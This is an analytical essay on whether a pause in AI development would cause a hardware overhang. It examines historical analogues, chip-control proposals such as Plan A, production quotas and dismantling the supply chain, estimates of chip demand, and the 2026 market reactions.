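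The danger also depends on more than the time available for research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a faster catch-up could raise the risk if danger increases more than proportionally with speed.

The author's case is weakest for people who expect the final climb to last many years, because if they are right, an overhang could take away much more time. The author considers reasons to expect this, including the possibility that greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns, and finds each implausible. But in the essay's conclusion, the author admits to asserting this point without argument.

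A contributor to a later discussion described a case in which even a small overhang would be dangerous. If governments paused only after AI had taken large numbers of jobs, the existing systems might be close to automating AI research. A modest improvement in algorithms could then start a rapid rise in capability, however much the pause had reduced the other inputs. An opponent replied that this argument holds only if mass unemployment is by far the most likely cause of a pause, the systems that cause it are nearly able to do AI research, and algorithms improve too late to prevent a build-up of chips but too early for safety researchers to make much progress. The contributor accepted that the timing condition was the most doubtful.

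### Overhangs in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical evidence in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), and his short answer to the title's question is "No".

He first described the pattern that the overhang argument predicts. A technology improves along a clear trend, stops for a while, then grows unusually fast until it returns to the trend. The stop must have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, because we could learn little about AI policy from a stop caused by a technical obstacle. The fast growth must come from an important input that kept improving during the stop, as chips might during an AI pause.

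Heninger searched for this pattern in a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production, and in 21 case studies of how performance had changed over time. He looked at several hundred graphs in total. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Car builders set no records between 1939 and 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. The armed forces had priority for these engines, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into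 the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier and made the rise more gradual.

Other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical cables shows almost exactly the expected shape, but the delay was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

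Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933) looks more like an AI pause because the government banned an industry and later allowed it again. Manufacturing methods improved in those years, and foreign producers kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though drinking also depends on habits and incomes.

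Nuclear power shows what people expect when a restriction ends. Construction costs in the United States fell during the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Advocates hope that looser rules would return costs to their old level, making reactors about ten times cheaper. Nobody predicts the millionfold reduction that would result if the 1960s trend had continued to the present. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overhang argument, since a reactor can't cost less than the steel, concrete and labour needed to build it. One reader of the study predicted that growth would be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster later. The essay on overhang risk predicts a similar sequence for AI.

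Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely remove a ban completely. When biologists ended their temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, for instance, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also ends the excitement that attracts investors and staff to a new technology, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs. He still regards a hardware overhang as plausible and worth considering, but he thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if at all. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, similarly calls a hardware overhang "a serious concern" but says there are strong arguments that it would not occur.

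Heninger's search is less conclusive than the hundreds of graphs make it look. Only a technology that an outside event stopped and later released can test the overhang argument, and he does not count how many of the graphs show one. Of the cases he describes in detail, the land speed record and Prohibition come closest. The land speed record partly caught up, and the data on Prohibition are too poor to tell whether the same happened there.

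### Navies between the wars

A reader of Heninger's study proposed another test. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets, and for some years they almost stopped building battleships. The limits lasted until 1936. During that time, engineers kept improving aircraft, which made aircraft carriers far more effective. By the reader's count, American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War.

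Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and appear to be wrong by a factor of ten at some points. Heninger found no dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

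Better figures might not settle the matter, because a country's naval tonnage depends mostly on how much it wants to spend on its navy, which depends on the danger of war. The historian made the same point about carriers, saying that the United States had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 only because it was fighting Japan.

The naval case still shows that spending on a restricted technology can rise very quickly if a crisis ends the restriction. An AI pause might end similarly, with one government racing to overtake another. A government in a crisis could pay for chips and staff much faster than private investors would, although it would still have to wait for factories. The essay on overhang risk instead assumes that demand would be weak during a pause and recover slowly.

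The treaty also changed what engineers worked on. American designers developed technology to get more performance from ships within the weight limits, much as researchers under a training cap might look for more efficient algorithms.

### Whether AI is different

Defenders of the overhang argument can reply to Heninger that AI's bottleneck may be computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. Another critic pointed out that AI researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after better hardware arrived, simply by running methods that had required too much computing power before.

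The land speed record supports this reply. It is the one clear case of rapid growth after an outside interruption, and it used jet engines, which other customers had paid to develop. Heninger's evidence therefore fits a narrower conclusion than "No", namely that catch-up is possible when the input has a large market of its own, and that there is little reason to expect it otherwise.

Until recently, AI chips had a market outside AI. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It adds that semiconductor factories can easily switch to new designs. This supports the commenter's objection that laboratories are not the only customers paying for progress in chips. Another participant expected robotics to need many chips even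 if AI stopped improving.

The essay's author, though, only needs laboratories to account for a large part of chip demand and no other buyers to take their place. A pause would then reduce investment in chips. When the commenter assumed that spending would keep growing exponentially, the author asked whether that would still be true in a ten-year pause. The flexibility of chip factories supports both sides. It let manufacturers move quickly from games to AI, and would let them move back to other products if AI orders fell.

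The prediction that fewer people would enter the field holds only for long pauses. Heninger expects students to avoid a banned field, and its staff to consider leaving, if they think the ban will last more than a few years, which is close to the critic's five-year threshold. Investors would react faster, but their money might also return quickly once the ban ended. Laboratories would need longer to recruit people who had found other work.

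The scope of the pause matters even more than its length. One participant agreed that the essay's reasoning holds if all AI research stops, since only hardware would then improve much. But he thought governments were far more likely to agree on a training cap, and he guessed that a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Companies would still profit from existing models and would have nearly as much reason as before to buy chips and pay for research. Barnett's findings support the participant on algorithms. Whether he is right about chips depends on how much of the demand for them comes from serving customers rather than from training and research.

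## The view that a pause must also limit chips

Some supporters of a pause accept that chips would accumulate and conclude that governments should control chips as well as training. An agreement to pause would then also set rules for how many chips factories make, who receives them and what happens to them if the agreement fails. The proposals differ widely in how many chips they would leave in the world. The stock would grow about 10,000-fold in ten years under the most detailed proposal, while the most drastic would have governments close the factories and scrap most of the chips.

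### Chips under Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that Forethought criticises, appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers behind it think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

The delay depends on joint American and Chinese control of chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments order chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Each government sends inspectors to check.

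The governments also trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power plant supplies, so they are hard to hide, and the governments can find many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop.

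None of these steps limits the number of chips. In 2032, the countries in the agreement cap the production of computing power and robots but still let it grow fourfold a year. Companies trade permits under the cap, and the American cap for 2032 is equivalent to 5 billion H100s. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say the permits hold growth to one doubling a year and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. The two rates may belong to different phases, because the stock grows much more slowly after 2033. The table uses the growth figures that Forethought quotes from a supplement to the scenario.

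| Period | AI capability | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Rises without a common limit | Output grows without a cap |
| 2030 to 2033 | Rises under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Stock grows about fivefold a year, with tradable permits by 2032 |
| 2034 | Still rising under the ceiling | Stock grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year |
| 2035 to 2040 | Paused at about the level of the best human experts | Stock continues to grow between 1.3-fold and twofold a year |

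Output never stops under this plan, though it may dip. If the stock grows fivefold in 2033, factories add 80% of the year-end stock in that year. At the middle of the later range, about 1.6-fold growth, they add 58% of that stock in 2034. Yearly output therefore falls by about a quarter, then passes its old level in 2035. At twofold growth it would not fall at all. (These figures leave out replacements for worn-out chips.)

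During the five-year pause, the stock of chips grows about tenfold at the middle rate, compared with almost 400-fold if it had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022. Plan A therefore slows the accumulation of chips considerably in its last phase, but only after the stock has grown far beyond today's.

The AI Futures Project accepts this accumulation because it prefers AI progress to come from larger training runs, not from better algorithms. Inspectors can watch a data centre, whereas an algorithm is information and spreads easily. Plentiful compute also lets developers run large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller, more efficient models that might reason in "neuralese", internal numerical codes that people cannot read. Companies in the scenario also need the chips during the pause to run more copies of the permitted models, although they are not allowed to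 build more capable ones.

The controls mostly exempt ordinary computers and game consoles. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might restrict consumer chips if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could cap the chips, require designs that do not work for AI training, or cap only the chips without such a design.

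### The threat to destroy accumulated chips

Plan A leaves most of the hardware overhang in place, so it adds a way to stop anyone from using the overhang, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country detects a violation, it stops sending the messages and destroys the violator's data centres.

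Forethought points out that destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. Plan A therefore also confines factories and robots to zones that the other country can easily destroy. By the 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the world's industry.

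Forethought doubts that a government would do this. It would have to detect the violation in less than a few days, or the violator might first finish an intelligence explosion or copy its models and algorithms to a safe place. It would then have to choose between certain economic ruin and a race it might still win. China would have another reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would reduce its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. In the scenario's 2040, China owns 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%, but each country also keeps some chips in storage, where the threat can't reach them. China has 8% of these stored chips and the United States 80%.

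If the threat deters violations, the overhang remains but nobody uses it suddenly. If both governments carry out the threat, only the stored chips and any hidden ones survive. The worst case for Plan A is a violation that neither government acts on, because the violator can then use the whole overhang.

### Limits on new supply

Forethought suggests reversing the plan's priorities. Governments would ban adding compute and building chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. This would prevent most of the hardware overhang. It would also be easier to undo, because governments could allow more chips if software progress proved too hard to control, though building them would take a while. Governments that had let chips multiply would have to destroy valuable property to change course, and few would want to. Forethought leans towards starting with software for this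 reason, but is unsure which approach is safer, because better algorithms could leak to secret projects and developers would have less capable AI to help with safety research.

A contributor to *AI 2040* favours a similar variant, "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and algorithms keep improving, but more slowly. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the contributor guessed that these restrictions could buy 15 to 30 years on their own.

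Production quotas are a more flexible version of the same idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a "Compute Pause Button", a system intended to halt training above a set amount of compute. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip, for example by its memory speed or its score on a standard test. Chip-producing countries would then agree on a production total and divide it among their manufacturers. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above certain amounts, and those that exceeded their quota could lose the licence or their access to essential equipment. Each manufacturer would record every batch of silicon wafers in a digital ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records.

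The proposal draws on three precedents, each of which suggests a different way to set the quota or pay for it. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs from estimates of legitimate use. A chip regulator would have to estimate how many chips customers need for permitted services, and that number might be large. OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, coordinates output partly for economic reasons. Chipmakers under a quota could similarly earn more on each chip, and their customers would then bear much of the cost. Under the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government paid farmers to grow less, and it could likewise pay chipmakers to produce less.

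Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose a size for the quota. If governments froze output at its level in the year before the pause, each year's production would add about 70% of the computing power installed at the start of the pause, given past growth of 3.3-fold a year. After three years, installed computing power would be about three times as large, compared with 36 times if growth had continued. Even a fairly generous quota would therefore prevent most of the growth. The quota would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, because manufacturers would otherwise fill it with their fastest designs.

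### Dismantling the supply chain

More radical campaigners want governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the industry that makes them. Governments would close the most advanced factories, especially TSMC's, and stop production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with optics from the German company Zeiss. Some versions of the proposal would also destroy the machines and disperse the teams that know how to build them.

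The AI Futures Project treats dismantling as a variant of Plan S, its alternative to Plan A. Plan S is a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. All major countries ban AI research, computer scientists come to see it as taboo, as biologists see human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. One reader doubted that a ban and a taboo could slow progress that much without intrusive surveillance. In the discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

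Governments would have to compensate far more people than under a quota. Campaigners suggest buying out the companies involved and paying owners of AI chips well above market value to hand them over. They argue that consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in a decade. But TSMC also makes the processors for many phones and laptops, so closing its factories completely would cut the supply of new ones. The campaigners leave open how much ordinary chip production would continue.

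Rebuilding could take many years, much longer than a factory upgrade, because companies would first have to make the optics for lithography machines again, and then the machines themselves. Much of TSMC's expertise is held by teams rather than individual employees, which helps explain why SMIC remains years behind despite China's efforts to catch up. Once factories had regained their old output, they would need almost another year and a half to replace the lost chips.

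The table compares the proposals over a three-year pause. The row for Plan A uses the growth rates for its last phase.

| Proposal | Stock after three years, as a multiple of the stock at the start | Who would need compensation | Time to restore supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, past growth continues | 36 | Nobody | None |
| Plan A | 2 to 8 | Few chipmakers, since the stock keeps growing | None, unless governments carry out the threat of destruction |
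| Quota at the previous year's output | 3 | Chipmakers, unless higher prices make up for lost sales | About two years for new factory capacity |
| Ban on adding compute | 1 | Chipmakers, their suppliers and owners of unfinished factories | Two years or more |
| Dismantling | Close to 0 | Owners of chips, factories and equipment | Probably many years |

### Hidden chips and lost services

Hidden chips matter more when chips are scarce. One of Plan A's authors accepted that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 graphics processors. Under Plan A such a project would matter little, because its processors, if they were H100s, would amount to 0.002% of the American cap for 2032. Without AI chip factories, the same processors might be one of the largest collections of computing power in the world. The author imagined negotiations over how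 to restart AI lasting until 2040. By then the secret project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

Plan A has the same problem on a smaller scale, because governments would miss up to 1.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. A reader found this hard to believe, because in the scenario superintelligence is about a year away when the pause begins, and companies publish new algorithms. The group's rule that ten times as much compute makes an explosion five times faster partly explains the estimate. By that rule, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute would be about 19 times slower, so a year's work would take almost two decades. It might take less time if the project could use published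 algorithms.

Better algorithms and hardware weaken any fixed limit on training, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a few decades, before progress makes it impossible to verify.

Strict limits could be unpopular if people lose existing services, but a government can avoid much of this loss by preparing. The AI Futures Project suggests modifying chips in advance so that they can serve customers but not train models. It warns that without this preparation, countries that agreed to a pause in a hurry might have to shut down most of their graphics processors for a time.

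Governments would also have to agree on what to permit. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario objects that it includes detailed ways to make all compute use visible to both countries, but no procedures for deciding what to do with that information.

Supporters of chip controls reply that a few companies control the key steps in making AI chips. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* describes a handful of companies, above all TSMC, as having outsize importance in the supply chain. Alexander says this makes new supply easy to control, and notes that governments already restrict who may buy advanced chips.

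This reply is convincing for new chips but much less so for chips already sold. A government can inspect a few large factories, but it would struggle to track the millions of small, portable AI chips that manufacturers sell each year. Large chip companies can also resist the controls politically. According to Forethought, Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and a quota or a closure order would threaten far more of its business.

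## How much chip demand a pause would remove

Unless governments limit chips directly, installed compute keeps growing during a pause as long as buyers want more chips. A pause removes some of this demand at once, because developers no longer need chips for the banned work. How much it removes depends on what share of the chip supply goes to AI laboratories and what share of their compute they use for that work. Companies disclosed enough in 2026 to make a rough estimate of both.

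### What laboratories use their chips for

AI companies use compute for inference and for research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training runs that produce released models, as well as experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For 2024, Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $6.8 billion cloud bill given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

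Anthropic has moved the other way. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, as Epoch AI calculates from press reports. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives newer figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and free users for up to 7% more. The rest went to training, research and staff use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

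| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About three-quarters | About a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | At most 34% |

The OpenAI figures probably leave out the chips that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. These might add a quarter to OpenAI's total, all of it inference, which would lower the R&D share for 2025 from 50% to 40%. Anthropic's R&D figure includes some work that a research halt might allow, such as safety research. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so its inference share would probably have been higher if it had kept less for research.

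A training cap would forbid only a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu took the R&D spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' listing documents. They then estimated the cost of training the models released about three months later, using assumptions about rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and, in 2024, 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure would be about 12%. The error ranges are wide, and final runs are an imperfect measure of what a cap would stop, because a cap would permit the final runs of small models and forbid some very large experiments.

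### The laboratories' share of new chips

Laboratories seldom buy their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A laboratory's demand therefore usually reaches chipmakers through a cloud company's orders. Nvidia told its shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, had contributed meaningfully to its revenue through cloud companies.

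The better measure is how many chips each laboratory uses. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These estimates add up to about 6.1 million.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of three months, which leaves about 16 million in operation, of which the five laboratories had 38%. Their share would be 31% if every chip sold was already running, and 51% if installation took six months. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, social media recommendation and advertising systems, and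 AI for images, biology and robotics.

The five laboratories' share of new chips is higher than their share of existing ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest of the market. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the two companies' compute to roughly quadruple again in a year, while the worldwide total tripled. On those figures, they would take about 27% of the chips added in 2026, having started the year with 18% of the stock. If the other three laboratories only kept pace with the market, they would take another 20%, bringing the five to a little under half of new supply.

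### The first-round fall

The first-round fall in demand, before prices change or anyone else reacts, is the laboratories' share of new chips multiplied by the share they use for forbidden work. With 45% of new chips going to the laboratories and 60% of their compute going to R&D, a research halt removes 0.45 × 0.60, or 27%, of the demand for AI chips. If final runs are 12.3% of R&D, a training cap removes about 3%.

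| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' share of new AI chips | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| R&D share of their compute | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| **Fall in demand under a research halt** | 15% | 27% | 40% |
| Final runs' share of R&D | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| **Fall in demand under a training cap** | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The low case assumes that every chip is in use as soon as a chipmaker sells it. The high case assumes six months for installation, which raises the laboratories' share of working chips. All three cases apply OpenAI's and Anthropic's division of compute to Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which have not published theirs.

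The estimate for a research halt may be too low because it covers only five companies. A halt that included China would also stop R&D at companies such as DeepSeek, and at many smaller developers elsewhere. If users outside the five companies devoted a fifth of their compute to R&D, demand would fall by 38% instead of 27%.

The calculation supports a participant's guess in the earlier debate that a training cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Even the 3% may not disappear, since a laboratory could use the same chips for smaller experiments.

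A fall of 27% would also do little to stop the stock of chips from growing. If every other use grew at the usual rate, installed compute would be about 26 times its starting level after a three-year research halt, compared with 36 times without a pause. The direct loss of demand therefore weakens the overhang argument only slightly. To prevent most of the overhang, a pause would have to slow the growth of demand for other uses too.

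### From demand to orders

Buyers order chips to add to a stock they already have, so their orders depend on how fast they want that stock to grow. Without a pause, a stock of 100 chips grows to 330 in a year, so buyers order 230. Under a research halt, if other uses grew as usual, buyers would want 27% fewer chips at the end of the year, 241 instead of 330. They already have 100, including those that researchers no longer need, so they would order 141. A 27% fall in the number of chips buyers want would therefore cut first-year orders by 39%.

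Chip purchases would still be twice as large as the year before, when buyers added about 70 chips to reach the original 100, so chipmakers would lose only part of their expected growth. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth in other uses, ignoring worn-out chips.

| Case | Orders in the first year, per 100 existing chips | Compared with no pause | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
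| No pause | 230 | Same | 3.3 times |
| Training cap, other uses grow 3.3-fold | 219 | 5% lower | 3.1 times |
| Research halt, other uses grow 3.3-fold | 141 | 39% lower | 2 times |
| Research halt, other uses grow twofold | 46 | 80% lower | A third lower |
| Research halt, other uses do not grow | 0 | 100% lower | 100% lower |

Growth in other uses matters more to chip demand than the research demand itself. If that growth stays near its recent rate, chipmakers would still have a boom after a research halt. If it slows to a doubling each year, orders would fall by a third from one year to the next. If it stops, nobody would need new chips until old ones wear out.

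### What would offset the fall

Other customers would quickly buy many of the chips that researchers gave up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 demand exceeded supply, despite record investment. Compute was getting cheaper, but usage was growing faster than prices were falling, so total spending kept rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The freed chips would lower the price of compute further, and some buyers who could not afford it before would start buying it.

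If other uses kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would absorb all the freed chips within about three months. New supply may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if other uses grew at only that rate, they would absorb the freed chips in about four months.

A single laboratory could take longer to fill its machines with inference. Anthropic would have had to serve about three times as much inference in the first half of 2026 to use all of its machines. Its spending on serving paying customers had grown 2.3-fold in the previous year, so at that rate tripling its inference would take about 16 months. Inference could grow faster if a chip shortage had been limiting it, or Anthropic could rent its surplus machines to other companies.

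Laboratories have already moved chips from training to inference. Musk's AI company built the Colossus 1 data centre to train its model Grok, but its mix of chip types made training inefficient. In May 2026 Anthropic rented the whole site, with more than 220,000 processors, mainly to relieve limits on customers' use of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* describes Anthropic as short of inference capacity at the time, so there was already demand for the chips. A research halt would free far more compute than Colossus 1, which had less than 2% of the world's working AI compute.

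Existing contracts would also keep AI companies paying cloud companies during a pause. In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's contracts include at least $114.5 billion for Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion for Amazon by 2036. Anthropic can leave these two contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. The main exception is its contract with SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. From early 2027, either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice.

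Much of the contracted capacity has not been built yet, so suppliers would still have reason to buy chips for it during a pause. But a customer that must pay for unused machines has no reason to sign another contract. A government ban might also lead the parties to renegotiate, especially if a laboratory could not pay. Anthropic would not face that problem immediately. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was nearly twice its total compute bill.

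### What would deepen the fall

The offsets depend on customers wanting much more inference each year from models that no longer improve. Invesco, an asset manager, identifies better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of growth in compute demand. Better models use more compute in training, and often more when they answer, because they reason at length or carry out tasks in many steps. A research halt would remove this source of growth and could also weaken adoption, since better models bring in new users.

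A pause would not entirely remove demand for chips to run AI models. Invesco thinks existing models are already useful enough for adoption to continue, especially as companies copy their abilities into cheaper ones. Many businesses have not yet adapted their work to the models they can already buy. But adoption that once seemed likely to continue for decades might slow after a few years, once most suitable tasks had been automated. A long pause is therefore more likely than a short one to reduce chip orders sharply.

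Anthropic's results show how much its suppliers depend on its continued growth. Its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls this a modest slowdown in growth and raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. To cover those contracts alone, Anthropic would need quarterly revenue about 50% higher than in the third quarter.

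Mowshowitz instead thinks the third quarter was slower because Anthropic's models had fallen behind its rivals' models. If he is right, the slowdown is weak evidence of how a general pause would affect chip demand. Customers who leave one company for a better model still need chips, and no rival could release a better model during a research halt.

Investors and lenders would react to expected demand before actual demand changed. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A cloud company deciding what to order in the first month of a pause would therefore have to guess how much inference customers would want more than a year later. If it expected the pause to last, it might postpone an order even while its existing machines were fully used.

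Debt makes such caution more likely. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing behind Anthropic's data centres alone. The most exposed borrowers are the "neoclouds", younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a pessimistic newsletter article, reports that the debt of one neocloud, Nscale, rose from $137 million in June to $5.5 billion in September, and that bonds of another, CoreWeave, yielded about 18%. Investors demand such a rate only when they see a serious risk of default. If a halt lowered rents, such companies might be unable to borrow for new chips at all. Their existing chips would still work, and a creditor or new owner could keep renting them out.

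### The market reaction of September 2026

In September 2026, investors had to price in a possible AI slowdown. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him. By the next afternoon in Singapore, contracts that track the shares of the memory maker SK Hynix had fallen about 2.5%, according to The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*. An index of leading chipmakers' shares then fell 6% over five days, according to the same newspaper's *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*.

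Other news affected these prices too. American chip shares had dropped 14% from their June record before trading opened on Monday, amid doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Investors also expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

Most analysts expected demand for chips to hold up, and some of their reasons would also apply to a binding halt. Customers wanted more compute than suppliers could provide. Companies that make memory, networking and cooling equipment already had projects under way. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets added that new safeguards would require more spending on cybersecurity and AI monitoring, which itself uses compute. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) found similar confidence among chip industry sources.

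Others doubted that a serious slowdown would happen. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments was not sure that the leaders' competitors would slow down and accept the current ranking. Invesco pointed to opposition from President Trump and commentators in China, and thought any pause might last only weeks. It also noted that Anthropic did not appear to have changed its investment plans. These reasons would not apply to a government-imposed halt that covered every major developer.

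Analysts also disagreed about how a slower pace would affect profits. Billy Leung of Global X Management thought it would give companies more time to earn money from what they had built. Hsiao (2026) suggests in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a slower pace could relieve laboratories that must pay for research and customer capacity at once. Chanana, however, warned that technology share prices rested on expectations of relentless progress in models as well as strong demand. Invesco called a lasting slowdown a threat to the infrastructure boom, and thought the real danger would begin if growth in compute demand faltered. The calculation of orders above leads to the same conclusion.

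We can therefore learn little about a binding halt from share prices in September. If investors believed that such a halt would halve the value of chipmakers, a 6% fall would mean only that they had raised their estimate of its probability by 12 percentage points. The same fall could equally have occurred because they thought a slowdown very likely but almost harmless.

Chip rental prices are a more direct measure of current demand, and they rose after the September announcements, so talk of a slower pace had not reduced the use of chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives late-October figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip and 120% for the newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

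### The fall in rental prices in November 2026

Rents then began to fall. In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its hourly price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12. The newsletter article *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) collects this and other figures. An index of actual rental deals showed that rents for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October. Since early November, rents had fallen 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200.

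SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, roughly 23% below the market price. If the report is correct, it shows that when a laboratory returns chips, the supplier lowers the price and looks for another customer. Neither company had confirmed the decision, and Musk said Anthropic would probably rent more.

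Anthropic's delay of pretraining began in the same month, but analysts gave other reasons for the lower rents. A new American rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so the data centres' owners needed other customers. Buyers also expected far more supply. JPMorgan had estimated that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. SpaceX had particular reason to find tenants early because most of its leases were short.

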